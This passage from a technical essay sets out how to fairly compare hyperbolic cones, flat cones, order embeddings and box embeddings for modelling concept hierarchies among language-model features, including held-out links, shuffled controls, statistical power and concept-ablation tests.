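*Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2026) comes closer to entailment cones while staying in flat space. It requires each embedding to have a higher cosine with others on its branch than with any embedding off the branch. This is equivalent to a cone whose width is set by the nearest off-branch embedding, with no cone loss. The check needs no training, so it is a useful baseline, but it requires knowing the branches in advance.

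### How to compare them fairly

A fair test would compare hyperbolic cones with flat cones, order embeddings, boxes and the plain list of links, using the same dictionary and list of pairs for all of them. The geometric methods should all store the same number of values per feature, which matters for boxes because each one needs two corners. In Yu and colleagues' test on the mammals in WordNet, with 90% of the implied links in training, one box method scored 97.6% in five dimensions and Ganea and colleagues' cones scored 82.9%, but a five-dimensional box takes at least ten numbers. In two dimensions, the cones scored 73.1% and the box method 48.2%. The comparison should run from about five dimensions to a few hundred, because the best method may depend on the number of dimensions.

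The methods also need the same loss where possible, the same tuning budget and equally good initializations. Flat cones can start from the hyperbolic ones through the conversion $K/\sin r$. The learning rate needs to be tuned separately for each method, because Bansal and Benton's best rate was ten times higher for hyperbolic embeddings than for flat ones.

The held-out links should include immediate ones. For each of these, the training set must also exclude any implied link that would reveal it. If "animal → dog" is held out, "animal → poodle" must be excluded too, unless it follows from another parent of "poodle". The WordNet method treats each point's coordinates as free parameters, so a feature with no links in training could end up anywhere. To predict that feature's parents, a method has to compute its point from something the language model supplies, such as the feature's average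 activation. All the methods being compared should use a map of the same size for this.

A shuffled hierarchy is a useful control when a learned map computes the features' positions from activations. The experimenter keeps the shape of the hierarchy, assigns the features to its places at random and trains again. The map should predict held-out links only in the real hierarchy, whereas free coordinates would fit both versions equally well because they are trained without the activations. For the statistics, the experimenter can follow Zhang and colleagues' *HiPACE*, which fixed its measure on one set of families before testing it on others. The test also has to be large enough to detect a small difference. The shuffle test in *Is the Geometry Doing the Work?* had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 13.5 points, but the largest difference in the released models was about 5 points, so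 its negative result does not rule out a small real effect.

False pairs should include reversed true pairs, siblings, and cousins such as "dog" and "pony", with a separate score for each kind. Reversed pairs test whether the cones get the direction right, and siblings test whether the cones are too wide. Both kinds are rare among random pairs.

Finally, the representations should be tested on tasks that use the order. One task is to repair absorption. On tokens where "poodle" fires and "animal" does not, each method infers the missing parents, and its answers are checked against labelled text. Another task is to switch off a concept together with everything below it, which Uyterlinde and colleagues found useful for correcting image classifiers. In a language model, switching off "animal" and its cone should make answers about animals worse without affecting answers about plants. The flat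 baseline would switch off the same number of features, chosen by cosine similarity, and the list of links would switch off the descendants of "animal" that it contains. Cones would have to beat both baselines on features whose links were held out.
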